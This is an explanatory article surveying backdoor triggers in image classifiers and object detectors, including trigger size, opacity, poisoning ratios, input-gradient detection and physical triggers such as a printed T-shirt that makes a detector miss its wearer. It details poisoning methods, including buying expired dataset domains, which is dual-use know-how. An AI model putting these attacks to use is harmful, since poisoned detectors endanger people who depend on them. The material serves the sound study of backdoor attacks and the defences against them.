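# Backdoor Triggers of Different Sizes and Their Detection with Input Gradients

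## Backdoors, trigger size and input gradients

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, the trigger may be one bright pixel, a white square in a corner, or a second picture laid faintly over the first. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary images, but returns a class the attacker chose when the image contains the trigger. Researchers have published such attacks since 2017, some under the name "trojans", and many later defences assume that the trigger is small.

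Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, proposed a defence against both single-pixel triggers and patterns that cover the whole image. It uses input gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. Whether gradient methods can handle triggers of any size depends partly on how size is measured, which varies between authors.

### How a backdoor enters through the training data

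A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which often number in the millions. To train the model, the trainer supplies images with labels, and a loss function scores each prediction against its label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the sum of the losses over all training images.

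The attacker needs no access to this procedure, only to some of the images. In the basic attack, they add the trigger to some images from one class, the base class, and label them as another, the target class. If the base class is "ship" and the target class is "frog", the training set then holds thousands of ordinary ships labelled "ship" and a few hundred ships that carry the trigger and are labelled "frog". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the total loss on such a set as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned images. Training lowers both, and the easiest way is for the network to use the normal features of ships and frogs for the clean images and treat the trigger as overriding evidence for "frog".

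A normal accuracy test does not reveal the attack because the test images carry no trigger. The backdoored networks that Chan and Ong trained still classified at least 95% of these images correctly.

The number of poisoned images can be small, but a poison ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which set of images it is a percentage of. Chan and Ong poisoned 10% of the base class, or 500 of the 5,000 training images per class in their data. Those 500 images give a poison ratio of 1% when measured against the whole training set and, once they carry the false label, about 9% when measured against the images labelled as the target class.

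Attacks vary in which images the trigger affects. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor as sending images of any class to the target class, and call it "partial" if the trigger works only on certain classes. Chan and Ong poison and test one base class at a time. In clean-label attacks, the attacker alters images but leaves their labels correct, because a person looking through the training set would easily notice ships labelled as frogs.

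Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that fool a classifier. An adversarial example exploits a model that nobody has tampered with, and its changes usually work on only that image. A backdoor trigger works on many images because the attacker arranged for the model to learn it. However, some calculated perturbations also work on many images, which causes false alarms in backdoor detection.

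*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes one practical way for an attacker to get images into somebody else's training set. Large image collections are sometimes spread over many web servers, whose domain names can expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls the part of the collection stored there, and developers who download it later will train on whatever the new owner has put in place. If the dataset's own list supplies the labels, the attacker does not have to falsify any of them. They can put a picture of a ship with the trigger at an address that the list records as a frog.

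Reese and colleagues also state that hidden triggers have not yet turned up in real use, and that they found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on a set of public models. This is only limited reassurance, because research in the same programme showed that detectors miss backdoors.

### The insertion formula and the meanings of size

Chan and Ong describe the insertion of a trigger with one formula, applied to every value *i* in the image:

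x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢpᵢ

Here x is the original image, p is the attacker's pattern, and x′ is the result. The mask m holds numbers from 0 to 1. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel value, 1 replaces it with the pattern's value, and anything in between mixes the two. For example, if the pixel value is 100, the pattern value is 250 and the mask value is 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130.

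The formula covers both of Chan and Ong's test cases. Their dot trigger has a mask of 1 at a single pixel and 0 everywhere else. Their overlay trigger is an unrelated photograph with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel.

In its plain sense, "trigger size" is the area a trigger covers, measured as the share of the image's pixels where the mask is above zero. Opacity, the mask value at the covered pixels, is a separate property. A third quantity is the total change, for which Wang and colleagues use the sum of all mask values. The figures for these triggers on an image of 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in all) are as follows.

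| Trigger | Area covered | Opacity | Mask sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot, one pixel | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |
| Patch, 14 by 14 pixels | 19.1% | 100% | 196 |
| Overlay on the whole image | 100% | 20% | 204.8 |

The faint overlay has a slightly larger mask sum than a solid patch that covers almost a fifth of the picture. The effect is not specific to 20% opacity. An overlay at 1% opacity has a mask sum of about 10, which is larger than that of a solid 3 by 3 patch, but it shifts each pixel by at most 2.55 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would see. A defence that looks for an unusually small mask sum may therefore miss a trigger that a person would not notice.

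The mask sum is only one way to measure a trigger's size. The square root of the sum of squared mask values is 14 for the patch and 6.4 for the overlay, which reverses the order given by the mask sum. Neither figure measures how much the pixels change. Pixel i changes by mᵢ(pᵢ − xᵢ), which depends on the image. For example, a white patch on a white background changes nothing.

Differences in notation can also mislead. Wang and colleagues use one mask value per pixel, as in the table, while Chan and Ong use one for each of the three colour channels, which would triple every sum. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, report transparency instead of opacity, so their 0.8 is an opacity of 20%. Their results are a good reason to consider area and opacity separately. On small colour photographs, most of the attacks they tried gained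 little when the patch grew from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, but most weakened sharply once opacity fell below about 40%.

Some triggers do not fit the formula with a fixed pattern. Reese and colleagues used colour filters, such as a sepia tone, as triggers. A filter computes each new value from the old one, so the pattern p would have to be different for every image, as it would for triggers that slightly bend the picture. These triggers cover the whole image, and the mask sum has no clear meaning for them.

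### What an input gradient measures

The input gradient contains, for each pixel value, the derivative of the loss or of one of the model's outputs with respect to that value. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss or output would rise or fall if the pixel became slightly brighter. Training also uses derivatives, but with respect to the weights, which stay fixed when the input gradient is computed.

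A model with two pixels and three classes is enough to show the calculation. Let pixel 1 be a genuine feature of the picture and pixel 2 the place of the trigger. The model gives each class a score:

- ship (the base class): 2 × pixel 1
- frog (the target class): 5 × pixel 2
- truck: −4 × pixel 1

The model then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. A clean ship image has pixel 1 at 1 and pixel 2 at 0. Its scores are 2, 0 and −4, and the model correctly classifies it as a ship. If the attacker sets pixel 2 to 1, the scores become 2, 5 and −4, and the model predicts "frog" with a probability of about 95%.

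The loss, and with it the gradient, depends on the label that one enters into the loss function. This need not be the label in the dataset. For cross-entropy and a linear model like this one, the gradient is the average of the classes' weights, each counted by its predicted probability, minus the weights of the entered label. For the ship with the trigger this gives:

| Label entered | Loss | Gradient at pixel 1 | Gradient at pixel 2 |
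|---|---|---|---|
| Frog (target class) | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Ship (base class) | 3.05 | −1.91 | 4.76 |
| Truck | 9.05 | 4.09 | 4.76 |

The model already predicts "frog", so with that label the loss is almost zero and the gradient is weak. With the label "ship", the gradient at the trigger pixel is 20 times as strong and has the opposite sign, because strengthening the trigger now increases the loss. Raising pixel 2 from 1 to 1.1 increases the loss for "ship" from 3.05 to 3.53, close to the increase of 0.48 that the gradient predicts.

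With the label "truck", the number at pixel 2 is the same but the number at pixel 1 is much larger, so the trigger pixel's share of the total falls from 71% to 54%. Chan and Ong expected a similar pattern in real networks. A poisoned ship differs from a clean ship only by the trigger, so changing the trigger is enough to return the network's prediction to "ship", whereas changing the prediction to "truck" also requires changes to the features of the object itself.

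The example oversimplifies by using a linear model, which has the same weights for every image, so a clean ship also has a gradient at pixel 2. In a neural network, some units are active only for certain images, and an inactive unit of the common type adds nothing to the gradient. If some units respond only to the trigger, their weights will appear in the gradients of poisoned images and be largely absent from those of clean ones. Gradient-based filtering of a training set relies on this difference.

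### Measures and datasets

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave out images that already belong to that class. A newer survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not exclude them in its definition. The choice matters when the rate is low. With ten equally common classes, a perfect model without a backdoor would score 10% if the test included target-class images and 0% if it did not. Chan and Ong mostly report the accuracy on triggered base-class images instead, which is low when the attack works and should recover after a repair.

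When a filter sorts training images into poisoned and clean, its sensitivity is the share of poisoned images it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean images it leaves alone. With the 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean frogs, a filter with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 450 poisoned images, misses 50, and wrongly flags 50 frogs. If specificity drops to 90%, it wrongly flags 500 frogs, more than the number of poisoned images it catches.

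Three datasets appear again and again in this field:

- **MNIST** has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, in grey, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- **GTSRB** has about 39,000 training photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, which researchers usually scale to 32 by 32 pixels.
- **CIFAR-10** has 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, in colour, at 32 by 32 pixels.

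All of these images are tiny by current standards. One pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image, a common size for larger models, so we can't assume that a result for a "one-pixel trigger" at one size holds at the other without testing it.

### What the defender has to work with

A company that trains its own classifier has the whole training set, including the poisoned images. It can compute an input gradient for every image, compare the images that share a label, remove or relabel the suspicious ones, and retrain. Chan and Ong assume a defender who can do this but does not know the target class, the base class or the poison ratio, and has no separate set of images known to be clean.

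Many users buy or download a finished model and never see its training data. Reese and colleagues gave this as the reason their programme concentrated on inspecting models after training. Wang and colleagues assume that such a user has all the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean images. The user can still compute gradients, but only for clean images, which do not contain the trigger. They therefore have to search for a pattern that would act as a trigger, and as part of that search decide what counts as a small one.

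A customer who sends images to an online service and receives only answers is in the weakest position. Without the weights, the customer can't compute a gradient directly. If the service returns exact probabilities, the customer can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values and needs at least that many queries. If the service returns only the class name, a small change to one pixel usually won't change the answer.

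## How trigger size affects a poisoning attack

In 2017, one of the first experiments on backdoors in image classifiers used a single pixel as the trigger, and another used a faint picture over the whole image. Later researchers varied the trigger's size while keeping the rest of the attack fixed, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

### BadNets: a pixel and a sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks only its accuracy on ordinary images. The firm is the attacker and can change anything about the training, which gives it more power than an attacker who can only add images to a dataset. Gu and colleagues still planted the backdoor with poisoned images, and adjusted the training settings only in some cases, to get the training error to converge.

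For MNIST's handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, or 0.13% of the image. This corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could activate the backdoor. The researchers attacked all 90 pairs of base class and target class. In the worst case, the network classified 99.91% of triggered digits as the target class, and no network lost more than 0.17 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits. They also tried a small pattern of bright pixels in the same corner, but the single pixel had left almost no room for improvement.

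In a harder version, the network had to read a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5, and so on, which required recognising both the digit and the trigger. It succeeded on more than 99% of the test images. The first layer of such a network slides small filters across the image, and some of these filters appeared to respond only to the trigger.

Gu and colleagues poisoned at least 10% of the whole training set, ten times the share in Chan and Ong's experiments. Higher ratios reduced errors on triggered digits but increased errors on clean ones.

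The second experiment used 8,612 images of American roads and a network that finds traffic signs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to the sign in each image. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of the stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. They also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after someone put a yellow note on it.

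An opaque trigger of this size hides part of the object, so some of the drop in accuracy has nothing to do with a backdoor. When the attacker wanted any wrong answer instead of a particular one, the yellow square reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 1.3%, but it also reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90% to 82%. An experiment on trigger size therefore needs a clean network for comparison.

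### A faint pattern over the whole image

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images with false labels. The paper tests attacks on a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. It counts an attack as successful only if the system names the target person with a probability above 85%.

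Chen and colleagues used two overlay triggers for their blended attack, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a field of random noise. The attacker can use a lower opacity in the training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and a higher one when using the backdoor. The table gives some of the attack success rates.

| Pattern | Opacity in training | Poisoned images | Success at 10% opacity | At 20% | At 50% |
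|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 2% | 115 | 37% | 83% | not given |
| Cartoon | 2% | 577 | 93% | 99.9% | not given |
| Cartoon | 5% | 115 | 24% | 75% | not given |
| Noise | 10% | 115 | 3% | 38% | 69% |
| Noise | 20% | 115 | 2% | 54% | 97% |
| Noise | 20% | 1,154 | 14% | 93% | 100% |

The trigger covers the whole image in every row, yet the success rate ranges from 2% to 100%. It depends on the pattern, the number of poisoned images and, most of all, the opacity when the attacker uses the trigger. A pattern added to the training images at 2% opacity changes each pixel value by at most about 5 out of 255, so a defender who inspects those images can see very little of it, even though the attacker may later use the same pattern at ten times that opacity.

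The 115 poisoned images are 0.02% of the whole training set, but all of them are labelled with the target person's name. An average person in this dataset has about 470 images, so the poisoned images make up roughly 20% of the target class. A defence that examines one class at a time is therefore much more likely to notice this attack than one would expect from the 0.02% figure.

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers. With opaque glasses of medium size, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%, both for purple sunglasses and for reading glasses with thin black frames. They then blended the glasses into the training images at 20% opacity and used opaque glasses only for the attack. The sunglasses still needed 57 images, but the reading glasses needed about ten times as many for the same success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn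 because they cover more of the face. However, the two pairs also differ in colour and shape, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of area.

Chen and colleagues tried to filter out poisoned images by discarding the 5% of training images whose pixels differed most from the average image. This removed none of the poisoned images with faint glasses.

### Triggers whose size is hard to define

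As with colour filters, no single mask and pattern describe the trigger in several later attacks.

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate a mask and a pattern specific to each image. During training, 10% of the images received their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% received a trigger made for a different image and kept their correct label, so that the classifier would learn to ignore mismatched triggers. The attack success rate was above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The classifier still labeled 88% to 97% of images correctly when they had a mismatched trigger.

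Such a trigger can be small in each image even though no small pattern works on all of them. Neural Cleanse, which searches for one pattern that sends many clean images to the same class, did not flag these models. When Nguyen and Tran left out the training on mismatched triggers, one pattern again worked across images, and the anomaly index rose to 9.43, above the usual threshold of 2. Saliency maps highlighted the trigger in older attacks, but here the highlighted area spread over the picture, probably because the classifier has to compare the trigger with the image content. A defender who averages input gradients over many images may find no common pattern either. The attack requires the attacker to train the model, so a company that trains its own does not face it in this form.

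Warping attacks bend the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet. The value at position *u* in the new image comes from a nearby position in the old one:

x′(u) = x(u + d(u))

The attacker applies the same displacement field d to every image. The field covers the whole picture, so the natural measure of trigger size is the length of the displacement. How much a pixel changes depends on its surroundings. In an evenly blue sky, the warp changes nothing because neighbouring pixels are the same blue, but at the edge of an aeroplane's wing even a short displacement can turn white into blue. The trigger therefore has no fixed pattern of pixel values for a defender to reconstruct.

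Such subtle triggers can make an attack less successful. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, compared an ordinary square patch with the warping attack WaNet and with SSBA, which uses a network to hide a short text in each image as an almost invisible change to the whole picture. When they poisoned 2% of the training set, the best success rates were 99% for the patch, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. With 0.5% poisoned, SSBA reached only 50% and WaNet only 12%.

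Clean-label poisoning can use a trigger of any size. The attacker adds it only to images that already belong to the target class, such as frogs labelled "frog". The network can classify these images from the frog alone, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. The attacker therefore needs a more conspicuous trigger, more poisoned images, or some way to make the frog harder to recognise. In CIFAR-10, the attacker can poison at most 10% of the training set this way, because each class makes up a tenth of it.

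The defender can still compare images that share a label, because the poisoned images are among those labelled as the target class. Relabelling them does not help, because their labels are already correct. The defender also cannot identify a poisoned image of a frog by removing the trigger and checking whether the prediction changes to another class, because the image still shows a frog.

### Experiments that vary the size

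Abad and colleagues ran the largest of the controlled experiments, with more than 11,000 backdoored models. They placed solid squares, in three colours and five positions, on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), and tested four network designs. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the whole training set. They started from networks that others had trained on a large photo collection, and in three of the four designs they trained little more than the last layer.

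The trigger sizes in this experiment, 4%, 6% and 8%, are the side of the square as a percentage of the image's side. The squares cover 0.16%, 0.36% and 0.64% of the image's area. On a CIFAR-10 image at its original resolution, even the largest would cover less than a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

Within this narrow range, trigger size often determined whether the attack worked at all. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned, increasing the side of a black square from 6% to 8% raised the success rate from 40% to more than 90% on ResNet and from around 10% to more than 80% on GoogLeNet. Squares in the middle of the image had almost no effect on most networks until they reached 8%. Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than the poison ratio. The comparison is reasonably fair, since both the area and the poison ratio varied by a factor of four.

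However, a larger size could not make up for a badly chosen trigger. On TinyImageNet, squares in the middle of the image worked, but squares in the corners mostly failed even at 8%. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images, where the background is already black, also had little success.

Pang and colleagues came to a different conclusion with TrojanZoo. Their attacker controls the training and may lose at most 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Most of the attacks gained little from a larger patch. On CIFAR-10 at 20% opacity, they gained less than 10 percentage points as the patch grew from 0.4% to 2.4% of the image. One attack, which uses the reflection of another picture as its trigger, gained more than 30 points, because a larger patch gives it more possible triggers to choose from. In a separate test with a single opaque pixel, most attacks did about as well as with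 larger triggers.

Their results on larger photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels, show that the mask sum is a poor predictor of an attack's strength. An opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels has a mask sum of 9, and a patch of 7 by 7 pixels at 20% opacity has a mask sum of 9.8. With the BadNets attack, the opaque patch succeeded on 90% of the images and the faint one on 11%, which is about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

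The arrangement of the pixels also matters. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack succeeded 72% of the time with a square of nine pixels and 98% of the time with nine pixels scattered at random. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater freedom in optimising the trigger. That explanation is not convincing for BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger rather than an optimised one.

### Why a larger trigger is easier to learn

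Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how readily a model picks up a backdoor. They trained it to minimise a weighted sum:

loss on clean images + β × loss on poisoned images + λ × penalty for large weights

The weight β sets how much the poisoned images count in training, from not at all at β = 0 to fully at β = 1. If the loss on triggered test images falls steeply as β rises from zero, the model learns the backdoor easily. A regularisation penalty keeps the model simple.

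The experiments varied trigger size only for simple two-class classifiers. On MNIST, the patch grew from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels (1.1% to 4.6% of the image). On CIFAR-10, it grew from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 pixels (6% to 25%). The classifiers learned the larger triggers at a lower β, especially when the penalty was weak. With a strong penalty, some classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and did not learn the backdoor at all, but this happened in fewer settings with the larger trigger.

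At the same opacity, a linear classifier can learn a larger trigger with a smaller weight penalty. Suppose a trigger covers k pixels at opacity m, and its pattern differs from the image by 1 at each pixel. To raise the target class's score by 1, the weights on those pixels must add up to 1/m. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it is smallest when the weights are equal. Each weight is then 1/(km), and the penalty is 1/(km²).

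| Trigger on a 32 by 32 image | Weight per pixel | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One opaque pixel | 1 | 1 |
| 3 by 3 pixels, opaque | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 by 3 pixels, 20% opacity | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| Whole image, 20% opacity | 0.005 | 0.02 |

Quadrupling the patch's area reduces the penalty to a quarter. Opacity has a stronger effect because the penalty is inversely proportional to its square, so the same patch has 25 times the penalty at 20% opacity as at 100%. This fits the results of Pang and colleagues on large photographs. The 7 by 7 patch at 20% opacity has almost the same mask sum as the opaque 3 by 3 patch, but its penalty is between four and five times as high.

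The calculation is also relevant to gradient-based defences, because the weights of a linear classifier are the input gradient of its score. The overlay, the easiest trigger in the table to learn, leaves a gradient about 200 times weaker at each pixel than the single dot does. When Cinà and colleagues plotted the input gradients of classifiers they had poisoned with a corner patch, the high values appeared in that corner. They note that the influence of a trigger over the whole image is harder to spot in such plots. The calculated figures are only a rough guide, because a deep network need not spread its weights evenly and clean images also affect the weights on the same pixels.

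### Why the studies disagree

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) is the smallest of the four studies but helps to explain the others. It used 112,120 chest X-rays and a network that reports which of 14 diseases are present. The study put black squares of 1, 4, 9 or 16 pixels on 40% of the training images and trained each model from four random starting points. The attack succeeded when the network reported the target disease, with a probability above a set threshold, in patients who did not have it.

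At the best point in training, the success rate was at least 99.7% for every trigger size. At the worst point, it rose sharply once the square had 9 pixels or more. With 1 or 4 pixels, there was at least one stage at which the trigger had no visible effect, because the network recognised the true diseases equally well on triggered and clean X-rays. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that larger triggers work better. Their advantage is that they work more reliably during training, which matters to an attacker who can't choose when the victim stops training. The best-case figures need some caution, because the control without a backdoor reached a "success rate" of 57% at its own best point with the lower of the two thresholds.

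The main conditions of the four studies are as follows. The poison ratios refer to the whole training set.

| Study | Trigger area | Opacity | Poison ratio | Effect of a larger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 0.16–0.64% | 100% | 0.5–2% | Often turns failure into success |
| Pang and colleagues | 0.4–2.4% | 20% | Attacker controls training | Under 10 points for most attacks |
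| Cinà and colleagues | 1.1–4.6% and 6–25% | 100% | 1–20% | Easier to learn |
| Nwadike and colleagues | 1–16 pixels | 100% | 40% | None at best, large at worst |

Part of the disagreement comes from attacks that already succeed almost every time. With 40% of the training set poisoned, one pixel is enough, so a larger trigger can't raise the best result. The same is true of the strongest attacks in TrojanZoo, two of which reached 100% success with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels at 20% opacity. Abad and colleagues found that the poison ratio made a great difference for their smallest squares and hardly any for their largest. A larger trigger can partly make up for fewer poisoned images, and vice versa, as with the faint glasses.

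The ranges of trigger size also barely overlap. The smallest patch in TrojanZoo covers more of the image than the second-largest of the three squares Abad and colleagues used, and much of the improvement they report came between that square and the largest. If attack success rises steeply over a short range of sizes and then levels off, one experiment can include the rise while another covers only the plateau.

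The model probably matters just as much. An attacker who controls the training can shape every layer, and the digit networks of Gu and colleagues developed filters for the trigger. Most of the networks Abad and colleagues tested could not do this because their early layers were fixed. The last layer can only use a trigger that already changes the output of the layers below it, and a tiny square may not change that output enough. The attack on AlexNet had a success rate near zero until the researchers trained more of its layers.

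Fixed layers do not protect against every trigger, though. Chen and colleagues repeated the blended attack on a face network in which only the last layer could change. Both patterns covered the whole image, but the attack now needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 93% success rate with the cartoon and only 11 to reach almost 100% with random noise.

A network's capacity affects how well the backdoor works even when no layers are fixed. Cinà and colleagues trained two deep networks for ten rounds on photographs, with 5% of the training set poisoned. The backdoor worked on 42% of the triggered images in the smaller network and 72% in the larger one. With 15% poisoned, the figures rose to 88% and 94%, which narrowed the gap from 30 percentage points to 6.

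These explanations do not fully explain the BadNets result in TrojanZoo. The attack's success rate was only 72% with the faint 3 by 3 patch, which left room to improve, and the calculation for linear classifiers suggests that a larger patch should have helped considerably. Yet it was among the attacks that gained less than 10 points. The attacker's control over training may be part of the reason. Pang and colleagues mixed poisoned images into every small batch instead of simply adding them to the dataset, which raised this attack's success rate from 59% to 72%. None of the four studies varied area, opacity and poison ratio together, which would be the direct way to find out why the gain was small.

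## Triggers that change size with distance in object detection

Most of the experiments described so far used one trigger size to train and test each backdoor. A physical trigger, such as a print on a T-shirt, appears at many sizes because its width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. A square print that is 50 pixels wide at 2 metres is 25 pixels wide at 4 metres and 10 pixels wide at 10 metres. Between 2 and 10 metres, its area shrinks by a factor of 25, from 2,500 pixels to 100.

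The person wearing the shirt shrinks at the same rate, so the trigger's relative size (its width divided by the width of the object it is on) stays the same at any distance. Gu and colleagues had already scaled their stickers to each traffic sign in BadNets, and later work measured how much this scaling matters.

### How a detector differs from a classifier

Whereas a classifier returns one label for the whole image, an object detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A single street scene may produce boxes for three cars and a cyclist. Researchers usually count an object as detected if a box of the right class overlaps the true box by at least 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

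Detectors also reduce the resolution of the image internally. YOLO-v3, for example, divides a 640 by 640 image into grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and detects small objects in the fine grid and large ones in the coarse grid. Classifiers also reduce the resolution, but they don't have to locate objects.

A misclassification attack makes the detector assign the triggered object to the target class, while a disappearance attack makes it return no box for the object. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) treats disappearance as misclassification with "background" as the target class.

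They also found that the usual success rate exaggerates misclassification, because a detector can return two boxes for one object. They tested an earlier attack on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Three detectors labelled over 99% of the triggered objects as the target class but still reported the correct class for 45% to 76% of them.

### Matching the trigger to the object

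Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, trained the detector YOLOv5 on COCO to overlook people who carry a picture of a face. They compared keeping the picture the same size in all poisoned images with scaling it to each person's box. They poisoned 10% of the labelled boxes.

| Trigger in the poisoned images | Disappearance rate |
|---|---|
| 20 by 20 pixels | 50% |
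| 40 by 40 pixels | 39% |
| 60 by 60 pixels | 40% |
| 80 by 80 pixels | 39% |
| 100 by 100 pixels | 33% |
| 120 by 120 pixels | 31% |
| Scaled to the person | 86% |

The scaled trigger still achieved 58% at a poison ratio of 1%, more than any fixed size achieved at 10%. The detectors found people without a trigger about equally well in all seven cases.

Among the fixed sizes, the largest trigger was the least successful, whereas larger triggers usually work better in classifiers. This is probably because many people in COCO photographs are narrower than 120 pixels, so the trigger hides the whole person and some of the background. Qian and colleagues do not state which trigger sizes they used to test the fixed-size detectors. If they used scaled triggers, the low success rates show the effect of a difference between the sizes in training and in use, which would also occur with a moving camera.

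Qian and colleagues then tested the attack at different distances in computer-generated scenes. The table shows how often the detector missed the person.

| Distance | Clean detector | Comparison attack | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 7 metres | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| 12 metres | 8% | 13% | 79% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 images. The researchers also printed the face on a real T-shirt and filmed nine videos. On average, the clean detector missed the wearer 2% of the time. The comparison attack raised this to 8%, and the full attack to 60%, with a range from 36% to 78%.

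Qian and colleagues argue that earlier attacks do badly in real scenes mainly because their trigger size is fixed. The distance tests support this only in part, because the full attack also included training against simulated physical interference. Matching the size does not solve the problem of viewing angle. In the generated scenes, the full attack's success rate fell from 100% to 29% when the person turned by 60 degrees. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) also found that fixed-pattern triggers became much less reliable when the distance varied from 1 to 5 metres and the angle from 15 to 165 degrees.

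An experiment by Dunnett and colleagues better isolates the effect of trigger size. They compared an earlier disappearance attack, which used one trigger size in training, with a version that used random sizes, testing both on triggers scaled to the object. Random sizes increased the disappearance rate from 33% to 55% on the detector FCOS, from 38% to 62% on Faster R-CNN and from 32% to 80% on DINO. On DINO, they also lowered the accuracy score on clean images from 44.1 to 38.5.

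Dunnett and colleagues developed an attack that works at many digital trigger sizes but succeeds less often on real objects. The attack requires control over the training procedure. They tested it on traffic signs, using a blue square as the trigger. On digitally altered images, misclassification succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the detector, and disappearance 93% to 98%. On photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, misclassification succeeded 68% to 90% of the time and disappearance 60% to 85%.

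### Why very small triggers can vanish

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained the detector DETR with an opaque trigger of 50 by 50 pixels in the corner of 640 by 640 images, then tested it with the trigger at different sizes. The misclassification rate was 87% at the original size, around 70% at 100 by 100 pixels, and below 10% at 10 by 10. When they added the trigger's values to the image instead of replacing the pixels, the rates were 76%, about 30% and about 20%, respectively.

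They attribute the failure of small triggers to downsampling. In DETR's usual form, neighboring positions in the final feature map are 32 pixels apart in the image. A trigger of 10 by 10 pixels fills at most a tenth of a 32 by 32 cell, while one of 50 by 50 covers the area of about 2.4 cells. If the network averaged the pixels in each cell, the small trigger would almost disappear before the later layers could respond to it.

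However, training can teach a network's filters to preserve a small signal instead of averaging it away. The detector in this test was trained only on 50-by-50-pixel triggers, so the unfamiliar size may explain part of the failure. Dunnett and colleagues used triggers only 4 to 24 pixels wide, and their disappearance attack still succeeded on at least 97% of the objects in COCO. Their attacker controlled the training, and their detectors had finer feature maps than DETR. Downsampling makes small triggers harder to learn, but it does not set a minimum size that holds for every detector.

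Liu and colleagues then varied the trigger's size, position and viewing angle during training. They left out very small triggers, which tend to vanish, and very large ones, which interfere with normal detection. The table compares this attack on COCO with one that uses a fixed trigger.

| Attack | Goal | 50 by 50 pixels | 70 by 70 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Misclassification | 85% | 77% |
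| Varied trigger | Misclassification | 85% | 84% |
| Fixed trigger | Disappearance | 97% | 87% |
| Varied trigger | Disappearance | 98% | 98% |

The change from 50 to 70 pixels is small, about the same as moving a camera from 7 metres to 5 metres from the trigger. Position mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues moved the smaller trigger across the whole image, the fixed version averaged 4% for misclassification and 16% for disappearance, compared with 83% and 91% for the varied version.

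### Relative size in open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector takes the names of the objects to find as text, so a user can ask for classes that were not labelled in its training data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora (2026) attacked one such detector, Grounding DINO. Their attacker trains a small set of additional inputs to adapt the model to a customer's data, and optimises the trigger at the same time.

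The trigger's width and height ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 of the object's box. The results below are for vehicles, with "bus" as the target class. The trigger was on other vehicles for misclassification and on buses for disappearance. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Relative size | Share of box area | Misclassification rate | Disappearance rate | Average precision for buses, without and with trigger |
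|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 90% | 100% | 81.5 and 2.3 |
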